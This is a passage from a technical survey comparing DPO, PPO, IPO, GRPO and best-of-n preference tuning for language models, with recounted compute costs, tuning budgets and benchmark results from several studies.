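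Compute was further from equal in the code comparison. PPO learned from test cases instead of a reward model, so each pass took 9 units (again with a critic of the policy's size) and its 16 passes took 144. DPO made one pass, which took 8 units. The feedback also differed. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO learned from programs it generated. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, DPO solved none, and the fine-tuned starting model solved 15.2%.

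Xu and colleagues slightly overstate PPO's advantage when they claim that it surpassed the other alignment methods in all cases. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, an iterative version of DPO was marginally safer than PPO. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

The SafeRLHF results also depend heavily on the choice of pairs. The table gives the helpfulness score, relative to a publicly released model, and the share of safe answers.

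| Pairs used for training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −1.62, 71.8% safe | 1.69, 99.5% safe |
| Without pairs in which both answers were unsafe | 2.46, 80.8% safe | 5.88, 92.6% safe |
| Also without pairs in which both were safe | −2.86, 95.8% safe | −8.04, 94.9% safe |

In the main results, Xu and colleagues compare DPO's score from the bottom row with PPO's from the top row. With the same pairs removed, PPO lost far more helpfulness than DPO. But PPO clearly beats DPO in the other two rows, and it seems to have started from a worse model, without the extra fine-tuning on safe answers that DPO had received.

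### A small lead on several datasets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, with DPO and with PPO on each of several preference datasets. They gave both methods the same prompts and trained PPO's reward model on the same labeled pairs that DPO used. They tested the resulting models on a broad set of benchmarks.

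PPO scored higher than DPO on average, and the difference was statistically significant. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The two scored about the same on factual knowledge and following instructions. Counting those last two differences as zero, PPO's average lead over the six categories is about 0.7 points. On UltraFeedback, the best of the datasets, DPO scored 61.0 and PPO 62.2. What appears to be the same PPO setup scored 61.7 in another of the paper's experiments, so PPO's lead on this dataset may be anywhere between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

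The reward model's size made surprisingly little difference. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 53% to 58%. The larger model was clearly better at picking the best of 16 answers, but this improved the trained policy only slightly. The larger model helped more when the training prompts resembled the test. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set, the policy scored 62% on GSM8K, up from 46% before preference tuning. Unlike offline DPO, PPO can use such prompts without new labels.

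Ivison and colleagues write that PPO needs significantly more compute than DPO, and note that they didn't measure FLOPs. Their training times clearly support this. On UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs, DPO took 9 hours, while PPO took three days on 256 of Google's TPUv3 chips, after about 10 hours of reward-model training. They don't specify whether DPO ran on 128 or 256 chips. Including reward-model training, PPO took about 9 times as many chip-hours as DPO if DPO used 256 chips, or 18 times as many if it used 128.

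The order reverses when compute is counted in forward units, with DPO using more than PPO. DPO made three passes over the pairs, which took 20 units, or 24 if the software recomputed the reference probabilities on each pass. PPO made one pass, with one answer per prompt and a critic that began as a copy of the reward model. This took 10 units, plus 6 for one pass of reward-model training, for a total of 16. PPO's answers could have been 40% longer than the stored ones before its total reached 20. The comparison was therefore close to compute-matched in FLOPs, apparently by accident, and PPO scored about a point higher.

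The hours fit this count fairly well. Generation took more than 95% of PPO's running time but makes up only one of the 10 units in the pass. The other nine took less than four hours, or about 0.4 hours each, and DPO's 20 units took about 0.45 hours each. (Reward-model training was slower, at more than an hour and a half per unit.)

Training the 70-billion-parameter reward model alone takes about 32 units. The complete PPO run takes about 47 units if the critic still had 13 billion parameters, and about 64 if it had 70 billion. That is roughly three or four times the compute of the smaller setup for another 0.6 points, which is about the difference between the two scores reported for the smaller setup.

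Ivison and colleagues also tried to make PPO faster by generating answers to more prompts at once. They kept the number of updates the same in all four runs.

| Prompts per round of generation | Answers per prompt | Relative FLOPs | Hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 61.4 |

The run with the most arithmetic took about half as long as the original. None of the faster runs matched the original's score, probably because several updates now shared one round of answers, which made the answers stale. This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, whose larger batches also averaged each update over more answers. But it limits how much PPO's running time can shrink without lowering the score. A fivefold reduction lowered the score by 0.6 points, which is most of the smaller estimate of PPO's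 lead over DPO.

The table sets out what each study held equal in its cleanest comparison of the two methods.

| | Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Ivison and colleagues, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Same | Same | Same |
| Prompts | Extra unlabelled prompts for PPO | Same dataset | Same |
| Tuning | Very little for DPO | Three improvements to PPO, batch size for DPO | Searches for both |
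| Reward model | Size not given | Size not given | 13 billion parameters, then 70 billion |
| Answers generated in training | PPO only | PPO only | PPO only |
| Passes over the data | Not given | DPO 2, PPO 5 | DPO 3, PPO 1 |
| Forward units | No estimate possible | DPO 14, PPO about 56 | DPO 20, PPO about 16 |

### The cost of tuning

These figures cover only final runs, and the search for good settings can easily take more compute than the reported runs. With the UltraFeedback recipe, DPO takes 2 forward units once, for the reference probabilities, and 18 per trial. PPO takes 6 once, for the reward model, and 10 per trial. A budget of 100 units therefore allows five DPO trials or nine PPO trials. Measured in hours on the same chips, DPO takes 9 per trial, while PPO takes 10 once and 72 per trial, so 100 hours allow eleven DPO trials or one PPO trial. Researchers usually run out of hours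 first, so they can tune DPO much more thoroughly.

Ivison and colleagues searched over three learning rates and three values of *β* for DPO. For PPO, they tried four strengths of the KL penalty, several batch sizes and up to three passes over the prompts. Full-length runs at the four penalty strengths alone would take 288 hours, compared with 81 hours for all nine combinations of DPO settings. The researchers did much of the search in pilot experiments and don't report the total hours.

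The search matters because PPO is very sensitive to its settings. On the introductory programming problems, the three improvements that Xu and colleagues found raised PPO's score from 18.0% to 44.4%. Iterative DPO scored 34.2%, about 16 points above PPO without the improvements and 10 points below PPO with them. A study that runs each method once, with settings from someone else's code, could therefore find either method ahead.

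*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a later family of open models, compared PPO with DPO without much tuning and found that PPO scored about the same or slightly lower. PPO took roughly 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, a ratio of 14 in machine-hours. The developers thought that more compute or tuning might well have improved PPO, but they ran most of their preference-tuning experiments with DPO because each run took less compute. That was sensible for a team with a model to release, but it means that the best DPO settings came from a much wider search than the best PPO settings.

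### Extra compute or better use of it

PPO may have led in the 2024 studies only because it used more compute, in which case DPO would catch up with an equal amount. Or offline DPO may not benefit much from more compute, because it can only use it to train again on the same fixed set of pairs, and eventually it overfits.

The dialogue results from Xu and colleagues are compatible with both explanations, but their code results favour overfitting. DPO would have needed almost 24 passes to use PPO's 144 units, yet after one pass on CodeContest it was already producing meaningless code fragments. They stopped there because performance had deteriorated. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues saw a much milder decline on dialogue, where DPO reached its best performance quickly and then slipped a little. They wondered whether this was over-optimization.

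Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why lowering the DPO loss further may not help. Suppose there are only three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero, and the only recorded comparison prefers the first to the second. If the policy gives these two the probabilities *a* and *b*, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

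This is as low as possible whenever *b* is zero, whatever the size of *a*. A policy that gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 is therefore optimal, although nobody judged the third answer. PPO can't reach this policy, because its KL penalty applies to the answers the policy generates, and an answer that the reference model never gives would incur an infinite penalty. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach by maximizing the learned reward also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss can't be reached this way. DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum only if the comparisons cover the possible answers well enough.

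Real language models give every answer some probability, so the example is extreme. Still, in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The problem also shrinks when the policy starts close to the data. On APPS, DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained code model and 12.8% when it started from a fine-tuned one, while PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%. Supervised training beforehand, at 3 units per pass, closed most of the gap between the two methods. This suggests that offline DPO can benefit from extra compute used before preference tuning.

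The UltraFeedback comparison is the best evidence against the idea that PPO did better only because it had more compute, since PPO led there with fewer FLOPs. It also weakens the overfitting explanation, because the researchers found that three passes worked well for DPO. PPO didn't improve overall beyond one pass, and its training sometimes collapsed. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model, the ability to follow precise instructions peaked after half a pass and GSM8K after one, while the score on AlpacaEval, which a language model judges, kept rising through all three. On AlpacaEval alone, PPO would have seemed to benefit from three times the compute.

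On SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues ran four rounds of iterative DPO, a semi-online method in which a reward model labels new answers each round. Assuming two answers per prompt, this takes 54 units of compute if each round trains for one pass and 78 if it trains for two, compared with 56 for PPO. At similar compute, 99.9% of iterative DPO's answers were safe, compared with 99.6% for PPO from the same fine-tuned starting model, but its helpfulness score was −2.96, compared with 4.47 for PPO. Training on new answers made DPO much safer, but on this estimate neither the new answers nor the extra compute explains PPO's lead in helpfulness.

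Researchers would need to train both methods on the same labels at several equal compute budgets, with equal tuning, to separate the explanations. They would need to test DPO's extra compute both on more passes over the same pairs and on new pairs that the starting policy generates and a reward model labels. If PPO leads even at the smallest budget, extra compute isn't the reason. If DPO improves with new pairs and gets worse with repeated ones, the fixed dataset is the obstacle. Checkpoints from an ordinary PPO run would give a partial answer. In the dialogue runs of Xu and colleagues, PPO had used as much compute as the whole DPO run before it finished the first of its five passes, and its score at that point would show how much of the lead came from the other four passes. They kept the checkpoint with the best validation score and didn't report the earlier ones.

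*CroCo* (2026), a later study of preference tuning across languages, offers indirect evidence. It compares offline and online DPO for a 9-billion-parameter model on Danish tasks. Offline DPO reached its best result, a gain of about 0.6 over the starting model, by step 200 and then stayed level. In that experiment, more training on the same pairs neither helped nor hurt, unlike the collapse on code. Online DPO, which generated 16 answers per prompt, stayed within 0.2 of the starting model throughout, so using more compute did not guarantee a better result.

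*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares many methods under one protocol and finds that their ranking changes with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online method related to GRPO came first at 58.0%, 8.9 points ahead of DPO. At 7 billion, the best method was SimPO, an offline relative of DPO that had been the worst at the smaller size. The differences also depended on the task. Methods 19.3 points apart on GSM8K were only 0.54 points apart on a harder mathematics test. The paper ranks methods by accuracy, not by gain per FLOP, but its results mean that a compute-matched test of DPO and PPO at one model size, on one benchmark, wouldn't establish which is better in general.

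## The same loss trained on offline and on fresh samples

Comparing DPO with PPO changes the loss, the number of networks in training and the source of the answers together. Two studies kept the loss fixed to isolate the effect of the source. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a close relative of DPO in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, and Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO itself in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Both groups got better results from answers the policy had recently generated than from offline ones, but neither matched compute. A recount of the compute suggests that the extra compute doesn't explain the first result. The second is harder to judge because the paper leaves out a detail of the offline runs.

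### Online and offline IPO at equal KL divergence

The relative of DPO is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic function in the DPO loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(\beta\,\{g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

As in DPO, *g_θ* is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. The IPO loss is zero when the preferred answer has gained exactly 1/(2*β*) nats on the rejected one, which is 5 nats for *β* = 0.1. Beyond that gap the IPO loss rises, which limits how far training should separate the pair, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling.

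Tang and colleagues used four public sets of preference pairs: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models side by side. They trained a "golden" model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels, then used it in place of human judges to relabel every pair. The offline policy learned directly from the relabeled pairs. The online policy generated two new answers to each prompt, and a preference model picked the better one. A preference model reads two answers together, while a reward model scores them one at a time. This preference model learned from the same relabeled pairs, so the online method had no extra labels from the golden model. Both policies and the preference model had 770 million parameters. The researchers tested each policy by having the golden model compare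 its answers with those of a fixed baseline policy on 2,048 prompts.

The researchers write that they "do not prioritize compute as a main factor during comparison". Instead, they compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. This follows a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, although those three warned against using KL as a common measure across different methods.

With both online and offline IPO, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, then fell as the policy learned to exploit errors in its training signal. At the same KL divergence from the starting point, online IPO generally had a higher win rate than offline IPO, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two.

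The two methods did not get equal tuning. Online IPO ran only with 4,000 updates, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and *β* = 0.1. For offline IPO, the researchers tried three learning rates, three values of *β* and two training lengths (4,000 and 20,000 updates), and pooled the results. This favours offline IPO, because its best result is the best of many runs. However, the online setting came partly from earlier work, with extensive tuning on the summarization task.

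The long offline runs also help show whether online IPO won because it used more compute. For each batch of prompts, the online policy generates two answers (2 units), the preference model processes both answers in both orders (4), the reference model processes them (2) and the policy trains on them (6), which totals 14 units. An offline batch takes 8. Ignoring prompt tokens, the online run took 56,000 units, a short offline run 32,000 and a long one 160,000. Training the preference model adds 6 to 12 units per update, so it would take more than 8,000 updates to bring the online total up to that of a long offline run. Tang and colleagues stopped training the preference model when its accuracy levelled off and don't report the number of updates. The long offline runs therefore probably used more compute than the online run, but offline IPO still had a lower peak.

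### Training offline on the online run's answers

Online IPO also had a much wider range of answers to learn from, since it generated new ones throughout training. To test whether this explained its lead, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run, along with the preference model's labels, and trained an offline policy on them. If the batches stay in their original order, this repeats the online run, because the same starting policy makes the same updates. They confirmed this, apart from small numerical differences, then shuffled the pairs and trained again.

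A shuffled run uses the same answers and labels as the online run. If it makes one pass and we count the compute used to generate the pairs, it also uses the same total compute, so this is the closest the study comes to a compute-matched comparison. Overall, the shuffled data was little better than the original offline data, so generating more answers can't explain the whole lead of online IPO. When the policy trains on each answer also matters. After shuffling, a policy near the start of training may get answers from a much later version of itself, and near the end it may get answers from the beginning. Performance fell only when the order changed substantially, so the answers don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

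One exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled run came close to the online one. The result also depended on the loss. With Best-of-2, supervised training on the better of two answers, shuffled data did about as well as online training, so the wider range of answers may be enough for that loss. With larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three tasks. The gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank more slowly.

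Better answers didn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues generated a new offline dataset with the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labelled it with the golden model. Offline IPO trained on these pairs for 20,000 updates and improved only slightly on the starting model. Pairs in which at least one answer came from the starting model worked better, even though the answers were worse. For offline training, the answers' similarity to what the policy would generate seems to matter more than their quality. A team can get such answers for 2 units by having the starting policy generate a pair for each prompt.

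Offline training also made policies better at ranking the stored pairs, but this had little to do with the quality of their answers. If we treat a policy as a classifier that prefers whichever answer has gained more probability, the offline policies ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50%. Yet the online policies wrote better answers, and among offline runs, classification accuracy correlated little with win rate. Offline training lowered the probability of the dataset's preferred answers, and lowered that of the rejected ones even more. Extra passes over stored pairs may therefore lower the loss without improving the policy's answers.

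The study used models that are small by current standards, and a model as the judge instead of a person. Still, it gives good evidence that extra FLOPs don't fully explain online IPO's lead.

### From offline to online DPO in steps

The shuffling experiment suggests that slightly stale answers should work nearly as well as fresh ones. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varying *s*, the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates answers, from 1 (online) to ∞ (offline). They also trained the same model with GRPO.

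The mathematics experiments used problems from NuminaMath, with an automatic check of the final answer as the reward. DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, chosen at random. The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters. DPO trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. The table gives accuracy on the two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, each with two GPT-4 models as judges.

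| | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
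| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, a little over half of online DPO's gain. On AlpacaEval with the GPT-4-1106 judge, it gained 26 points, compared with 56 for online DPO. Semi-online DPO did about as well as online DPO on most measures. On Math500, the semi-online and online runs differed by about the size of the reported errors, so the results show no sign that staler answers were worse, even at *s* = 100.

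Semi-online training does less well on ArenaHard with the GPT-4o judge, where the run with *s* = 10 scored 43.0, closer to offline DPO than to online DPO. With the other judge, *s* = 10 and *s* = 1 scored almost the same on this benchmark, so the result is hard to interpret. In chat, *s* = 100 was too unstable to use. With only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, the policy goes through all of them in 32 updates, so at *s* = 100 it would make about three passes between refreshes.

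The loss differed slightly between the mathematics runs. The semi-online and online runs updated the reference model along with the generating copy, while the offline run kept the original reference. Without these updates, online DPO's answers became very short and its reward fell. Some of the improvement over offline DPO may therefore come from updating the reference. The chat runs don't have this problem because they all kept a fixed reference.

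### What the chat and mathematics runs cost

The chat runs trained for 1,500 updates, about 47 passes over the 1,000 prompts. Their total compute depends on how many answers Lanchantin and colleagues sampled for each DPO pair and whether the offline run kept using the same answers. They report neither, even in the appendix. The table shows the possibilities for two and eight answers per prompt, assuming a reward model the same size as the policy. One forward unit is a pass over one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts.

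| Chat run, 47 passes | Forward units, two answers per prompt | Forward units, eight answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, one stored pair per prompt | 288 | 300 |
| Offline DPO, new answers from the starting model on each pass | 564 | 1,128 |
| Semi-online or online DPO | 564 | 1,128 |
| GRPO | 564 | 2,256 |

If the offline run reused one set of answers, online DPO had two to four times as much compute. The offline run would also have trained on the same 1,000 pairs 47 times, which raises the risk of overfitting. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using a separate set of prompts, so they could have avoided the worst overfitting by choosing an early checkpoint, but the offline policy would then have had even less training.

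Two details suggest that the starting model generated new answers throughout the offline run. Each training step in the software begins by generating answers, and for mathematics the researchers plotted the entropy of the offline run's sampled answers (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) during training. If so, all the DPO runs used nearly the same compute, and the 30-point lead on AlpacaEval would come almost entirely from using an updated policy to generate the answers. Online DPO would still have used somewhat more compute, because its answers grew longer as it learned to exploit the reward model's preference for length.

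A fairer comparison would use the offline budget to train once on each of 47,000 different prompts instead of 47 times on each of 1,000. With eight answers per prompt, this would also take 1,128 units, and WildChat has a million conversations to draw from. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't try this, so their chat results can't show how well offline DPO does when the compute is used on new prompts.

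Repetition was probably less of a problem in mathematics, which had about 257,000 training problems, so one pass would take about 4,000 updates. About half the problems in each batch produced no DPO pair because the sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, but the policy still had to generate those answers. With *n* answers per problem and no reward model to run, online DPO therefore took about *n* + 4 units per pass.

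GRPO used eight answers per problem and took 40 units of compute, or 24 if the software skipped problems whose answers all got the same reward. Online DPO scored about the same and would have used less compute unless it sampled more than 20 answers per problem. It saves compute by training on two answers instead of eight. Training DPO on every combination of correct and incorrect answers made no substantial difference, so leaving out the other answers doesn't seem to have hurt much.

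GRPO's score on Math500 rose from 55.7 with four answers per problem to 58.1 with eight, and was 57.6 with twelve. Using eight or twelve answers took two or three times as much compute per problem as using four, but the researchers don't report a run with four answers and twice as many updates.

Semi-online DPO saves time but no FLOPs, so its benefit doesn't show up in a comparison by FLOPs alone. Chat training with online DPO lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, a drop that chat benchmarks don't measure.

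### Offline answers with a moving reference model

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that much of the gap between offline and online training comes from the objective, and that a different objective can close the gap without fresh answers. Every *k* updates, they replace the reference model with the policy from just before the latest update. They also clip each token's ratio of policy probability to reference-model probability before it enters the loss. In their main experiments, they clip the ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48, and a token whose original ratio is outside this range has no effect on the update.

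The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices in which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of typical ones. Liu and colleagues argue that answers from the current policy are closer than offline answers to what people expect the policy to produce. They also show mathematically that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a similar bias. The experiments test only the changes to the objective, so the results could hold even if the psychological explanation is wrong.

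The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions, using DPO, GRPO and KTO, a method that learns from individual good and bad answers instead of pairs. The offline answers came from other models, while the online answers to the same prompts came from the policy being trained. The same reward model scored both sets, and every run used the same number of examples. With the ordinary objectives, the online policies' win rates on AlpacaEval were 1.3 to 1.6 times the offline policies'. With the new objectives, offline training matched online training. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but closing the gap also required clipping.

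Liu and colleagues report that offline GRPO with the new objective trained more than six times as fast as online GRPO, but the difference in FLOPs is much smaller. For each answer, online training takes 1 unit of compute to generate, 1 to score, 1 for the reference model and 3 to train, or 6 in total. Offline training with the new objective takes 4 because it skips generation and scoring. It still has to run the reference model, because the reference keeps changing and its probabilities can't be stored in advance. Online training therefore uses about 1.5 times as many FLOPs, and the rest of the speedup comes from avoiding slow token-by-token generation. Over a single pass, even the difference in FLOPs disappears if we count the compute used to generate the offline answers with other models of similar size and to score them.

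The method gave significantly worse results when trained on the quarter of examples that were least likely under the starting model than when trained on the rest. This fits the finding by Tang and colleagues that offline answers should resemble the starting model's own. A team may therefore have to generate suitable answers, or at least select from existing ones by running the starting model over them, which takes another unit of compute per answer.

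In mathematics, the researchers tested stale answers instead of answers from other models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and generated 64 batches of answers at once, every 64 updates. The total number of answers stayed the same, so this saved no generation FLOPs. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse with the stale answers, but the new objective reached 59.3% accuracy on Math500 with them, the same as online GRPO. The reference model had to be updated less often here, every 12 to 24 steps, because updating it at every step made the reward collapse.

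These results make the mathematics comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues harder to interpret. They updated the reference model in the online and semi-online runs but not in the offline one, and updating it was the change that helped offline training most in *Humanline*. An offline run with a moving reference would show how much of the 5-point difference on Math500 comes from the answers rather than the reference updates. Those updates can't fully explain the difference in chat, where online DPO did much better than offline DPO even with a fixed reference.

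### Why a reward model can help without new labels

It is still unclear why online training helps when its reward model learns from the same labels as offline DPO. Generating new answers adds no human judgements, and a reward model can lose information from its training labels but cannot add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches reach the same result under ideal conditions.

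The proof builds on the derivation of DPO, in which the policy's probabilities replace a separate reward model. If the reward models and policies can represent exactly the same set of rewards, fitting either to the recorded preferences gives the same result. The optimal policy for the fitted reward, which reinforcement learning is meant to find, is then the one offline training has already found. The proof assumes perfect optimization and, in the version with a reference model, that the set of policies includes the best possible ones.

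In practice, the results differed. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports experiments that used the DPO loss throughout to train Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. In what the researchers call online DPO, the starting policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model of the same size ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. All the summaries were generated before training began, so by the definition used here, this is offline training on the starting policy's own answers, with a reward model as the judge. The table gives the percentage of summaries from the 1.4-billion-parameter model that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones.

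| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Win rate | Forward units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 0 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 8 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | 14 |
| One round of new summaries | 56.1% | 64 |
| Offline DPO, then one round of new summaries | 59.3% | 72 |

The researchers matched the methods by number of updates, but not by compute. Offline DPO and the single round of new summaries each made one pass, and the two longer procedures each made two. The round of new summaries took 64 units of compute (50 to generate and score the summaries, 8 for DPO and 6 to train the reward model), eight times as much as one pass of offline DPO. Counting the posts, which are longer than the summaries, would reduce this ratio. A second pass of offline DPO added 2.5 points, but the experiment doesn't show whether offline DPO would have kept improving if it had used as much compute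 as the round of new summaries.

More compute didn't always help the other method much either. Adding posts from the supervised fine-tuning data more than doubled the number of prompts, and so roughly doubled the compute. But the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6%, and from 60.8% to 61.2% for a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Swamy and colleagues think the reason is a generation–verification gap, meaning that for many tasks it is easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. A reward model for summaries only has to recognize whether a finished summary covers the main points, while a policy has to choose each word so that the rest of the summary can still turn out well. In offline DPO, the policy must learn to write directly from the labels. With a reward model, the labels only have to teach judging, and the policy then learns to write by generating answers that the reward model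 scores. This second step adds no information about people's preferences, but it limits the search to policies that are optimal for a fairly simple reward. On this account, extra compute partly makes up for a shortage of labels.

Results in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* support this explanation. On held-out comparisons, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model had an average likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the DPO policy used as a judge. Tang and colleagues also found that preference models ranked pairs more accurately than policies of the same size. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was also about as good as a 6.9-billion-parameter one at picking the best of several summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. If that holds during training, a team could use the smaller model to score 25 answers with about 5 units of compute instead of 25.

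If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers tried two such tasks. For summaries of only two words, a round of new answers raised offline DPO's win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other task, the reward was the overlap with a human-written summary that the model couldn't see. Offline DPO scored 0.354, compared with 0.352 after a round of new answers and 0.358 after a second offline pass. The prediction held in both tasks, but the second result has another possible explanation. A reward model that can't see the human-written summary may be bad at predicting the overlap, and training with a bad reward model wouldn't help under any theory.

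Another experiment suggests that the source of the offline pairs explains part of the gap. When the researchers replaced the human-labeled pairs with pairs generated by the starting policy and labeled by GPT-4o, offline DPO reached a win rate of 56.8%, compared with 58.8% for a round of new summaries from the same policy. The difference shrank from 6.4 points to 2, though GPT-4o was also the judge in the test, which may have raised both scores. Including the generation of the pairs, offline DPO uses only 10 units, not counting GPT-4o's labeling. A round of new summaries from the trained DPO policy raised the win rate to 65.2%, which suggests that updating the policy that generates the answers can help more than ranking many answers from the original one. But in the main experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, starting from the DPO policy gave a slightly lower win rate (59.4%) than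 starting from the fine-tuned one (60.8%).

The generation–verification gap doesn't easily explain the result of the shuffling experiment. The offline policy trained on the preference model's labels for every pair from the online run, so it had the benefit of the simpler judge, but it still did worse. The preference model's labels seem to help most when the answers are close to what the policy would write at that point in training.

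## Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Online training uses a reward model to update the policy, while best-of-*n* uses the same reward model to choose among *n* answers from an unchanged policy. Best-of-*n* needs no policy training and little tuning, since *n* is its only setting, but it has to generate and score *n* answers for every query. Which method takes less compute therefore depends on how many queries the system will answer.

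### When training pays for itself

Suppose for now that both methods give equally good answers. In the earlier example with 8-billion-parameter models, best-of-16 takes 32 forward passes over an answer for each query, 16 to generate and 16 to score. The trained policy takes one, so best-of-16 takes 31 extra passes. The online DPO run used 12 forward units on 60,000 prompts, or 720,000 passes. Dividing by 31 shows that the run pays for itself after about 23,000 queries. In general, the break-even number of queries is

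$$Q = \frac{P\,T}{n(1+\rho) - 1}$$

*P* is the number of training prompts, *T* is the compute of the training run in forward units, and *ρ* is the size of the reward model relative to the policy. The compute for training the reward model cancels out because online DPO and best-of-n both need one.

A public chatbot would quickly exceed 23,000 queries, but a benchmark of 1,000 questions takes only 31,000 extra passes, about 4% of the compute of the online DPO run. A paper that tests best-of-16 on a benchmark can therefore correctly report that the method used far less compute than online training, even though it would use far more in a large deployment.

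The table gives the break-even number of queries for other values of *n* and other reward models. The policy always has 8 billion parameters.

| *n* | Online DPO, 1-billion reward model | Online DPO, 8-billion reward model | Online DPO, 70-billion reward model | GRPO, 8-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 176,000 | 103,000 | 43,000 | 411,000 |
| 16 | 36,000 | 23,000 | 11,000 | 93,000 |
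| 64 | 8,700 | 5,700 | 2,600 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 360 | 170 | 1,400 |

A larger reward model increases the compute of both methods, but by a larger factor for best-of-n. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters multiplies the compute of the online DPO run by 2.3 and the extra compute per query of best-of-16 by 5. Tuning, however, favors best-of-n. If the team needs ten online DPO runs to find good settings, it breaks even with best-of-16 only after about 232,000 queries.

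Offline DPO breaks even much sooner because it needs no reward model. Its training takes 8 units, only 2 more than the 6 needed to train a reward model for best-of-n, and it makes up the difference after about 3,900 queries at *n* = 16. In the dialogue experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO matched or beat best-of-128, so equal quality was a reasonable assumption there. At *n* = 128, DPO makes up the 2-unit difference after about 470 queries.

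If quality isn't equal, the right comparison is with the *n* that gives answers as good as the trained policy's. An online DPO policy only as good as best-of-4 needs 103,000 queries to break even, while one as good as best-of-64 needs 5,700. A team can also use best-of-n with the trained policy. If four answers from the trained policy are as good as sixteen from the original, each query takes 24 fewer passes, and the training run breaks even after 30,000 queries. But if the trained policy never gets as good as best-of-n, the team has to decide how much the extra quality is worth.

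Best-of-n can look better when measured by time than by FLOPs. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) points out that *n* hardly affects the user's wait, because the answers can be generated in parallel. On a chip with few users, sixteen answers can share each fetch of the model's weights and take little longer than one. A busy server already fills its batches with other users' answers, so the extra answers take up capacity.

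### WebGPT

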